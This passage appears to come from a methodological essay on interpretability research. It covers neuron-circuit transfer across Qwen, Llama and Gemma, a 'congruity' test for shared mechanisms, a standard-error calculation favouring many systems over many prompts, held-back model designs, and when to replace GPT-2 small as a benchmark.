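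In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found more agreement by looking for a pattern than by looking for particular parts. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with values recorded while the model answered only the first step. The model then began its answer with the intermediate name, such as "Simba", on 9 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

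Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. For some of the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened for 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. The intervention works in all three families, but they differ in how many neurons it needs and how often a second, separate group also works.

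Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a result can mislead even when it transfers to new questions. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, and doing so had nearly the same effect on ten new questions. The neurons supply a constant signal that the model needs, although the result could be mistaken for evidence that they store facts about capitals. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied. Setting the neurons to zero has the same effect on every question partly because they don't distinguish between questions.

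### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

These comparisons require someone to work out a mechanism, or at least its parts, in each network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without having to describe it. They reason that changing parts of a network outside its circuit produces variants with the same mechanism. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should be no closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the other network.

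Each round of the test has three steps:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one variant's activations into another's.
3. For each network, add a point if one of its variants is at least as similar to its sibling as to a variant of the other network.

After n rounds with a total of s points, the score, which they call congruity, is

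congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks are indistinguishable, siblings win about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If siblings always win, s is 2n and the score is 0. In ten rounds, 12 sibling wins out of 20 comparisons would give a score of 0.8.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on 600 small transformers, each built to follow one of six known programs for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program scored 0.01. The test can therefore detect partial similarity as well as identity.

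On IOI, the averages within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between the families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, but members of a family also share training data and much of their architecture, which could make their activations similar whatever the mechanism. A more informative comparison would use networks from one family with different mechanisms, or networks from different families with the same mechanism. Researchers also need to know which components lie outside the circuit to run the test, so they still have to find the circuit, even though they don't have to explain it.

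### The sampling calculation

Suppose a researcher can afford 1,000 prompts and wants to estimate a method's average faithfulness score over a whole class of networks. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of the true scores between systems, σₚ the standard deviation between prompts on one system, k the number of systems and n the number of prompts on each. The standard error of the average is

SE = √(σₛ²/k + σₚ²/(kn))

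With σₛ = 0.2 and σₚ = 0.3, the researcher's options include:

- 1,000 prompts on one system: √(0.04 + 0.00009) ≈ 0.20
- 100 prompts on each of ten systems: √(0.004 + 0.00009) ≈ 0.06

Extra prompts shrink only the second term, so a million prompts on one system would still leave an error of 0.20. Ten prompts on each of ten systems would reduce it to 0.07. A researcher with one system may not notice the problem, because the error calculated from the spread across 1,000 prompts is only 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.01. That is the correct error for the average on that system, but it is about twenty times too small for the average across the class.

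The formula assumes that the systems are a fair sample of the target class, chosen independently of one another. Trott points out that the available models aren't a representative sample, since people built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Related models are a further problem. Suppose that, of the variance of 0.04 between systems, 0.03 lies between families and 0.01 between seeds of the same family. With 100 prompts on each system, the error then depends on which ten systems the researcher picks:

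| Ten systems | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Ten seeds from one family | 0.18 |
| Five seeds from each of two families | 0.13 |
| One model from each of ten families | 0.06 |

Ten seeds of Pythia-160M are therefore a good sample for a claim about Pythia-160M and a poor one for a claim about language models.

To compare two methods, researchers should run both on the same systems and analyse the difference between their scores on each system. If some systems are hard for both methods, the differences will usually vary less than the scores, and fewer systems will be enough.

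### A design with held-back systems

Nobody can study ten networks as thoroughly as researchers have studied GPT-2 small, but most of the ten don't need it. A practical design has one system for depth, several for comparison and a few that nobody touches until the method is final. A group developing a circuit-finding method might divide them like this:

| Purpose | Example | Work on each |
|---|---|---|
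| Depth | One seed of Pythia-160M | Exhaustive interventions, and checks of individual heads by hand |
| Comparison | Two earlier checkpoints, four other seeds, Pythia-410M, a Stanford GPT-2 replica | The standard procedure, with a note of what differs from the main system |
| Held back | Three more seeds, and a small OLMo and a small Gemma | One run, after the group has fixed the method |

The held-back set needs at least one unfamiliar model family, because testing on new seeds can't reveal that a method relies on something all Pythia models share. If the method is for auditing, the set should also cover several ways of planting a behaviour, since scores depend so much on how it is planted.

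Before running anything on the held-back systems, the group should write down the code version, thresholds, prompts and measure, and what result would count as failure. If they change the method because of the results, the systems they looked at become comparison systems, and they need new held-back systems to test the next claim. Shao and colleagues held back tasks but not models, so their results show that the matrix works on new tasks for a pair of models it has learned, but don't show whether it works on a new pair.

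If the models are public, only a group's self-discipline keeps it from using the held-out ones during development. It would be more reliable for someone else to train a small network from new random seeds and release the resulting models only after developers have submitted their methods.

### When to replace a system

A system may need replacing when its scores have saturated, meaning the differences between good methods are smaller than the margin of error. Researchers should first check whether a harder measure would separate the methods. In one comparison on InterpBench, several methods came close to the maximum score for ranking edges, but ACDC, the highest scorer, still chose many wrong edges when Tan and colleagues limited its circuits to the correct size.

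Methods can also become tuned to a system's quirks. This has happened if methods developed on the familiar network lose much more performance than methods developed elsewhere when both are moved from that network to others of the same design trained from new seeds. GPT-2 small is worth checking for this because Gurnee and colleagues found three times the share of universal neurons in its design as in the two other designs, and IOI took a larger set of heads in OpenAI's copy than in any of Stanford's replicas.

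Researchers should also replace a system, at least for some purposes, when it lacks behaviour that people want to explain in current models. GPT-2 small, for instance, is not useful for studying refusals or long chains of written reasoning. But researchers should test carefully before deciding that a behaviour is missing. Xu reports that GPT-2 small fails at IOI, preferring the right name in only 57 per cent of prompts, whereas the original IOI study found that it almost always preferred the right name. Such a large gap probably comes from the prompts or the set-up, so Xu's result would be a bad reason to retire the model.

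Replacing a shared system means redoing a lot of work, because trained dictionaries, verified circuits and catalogues of heads don't carry over. Old scores also stop being comparable with new ones. For example, a method that scores 0.6 on the new system looks worse than an earlier method that scored 0.8 on the old one, but it is an improvement if the earlier method scores only 0.5 on the new system. Groups should therefore use both systems for a while and run the main old methods on the new one. They should also keep the same tasks at first, so that any change in the results comes from the network and not from the prompts.

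The old system can still serve as a quick first test. For example, a new circuit-finding method is probably flawed if it can't recover the well-established parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.
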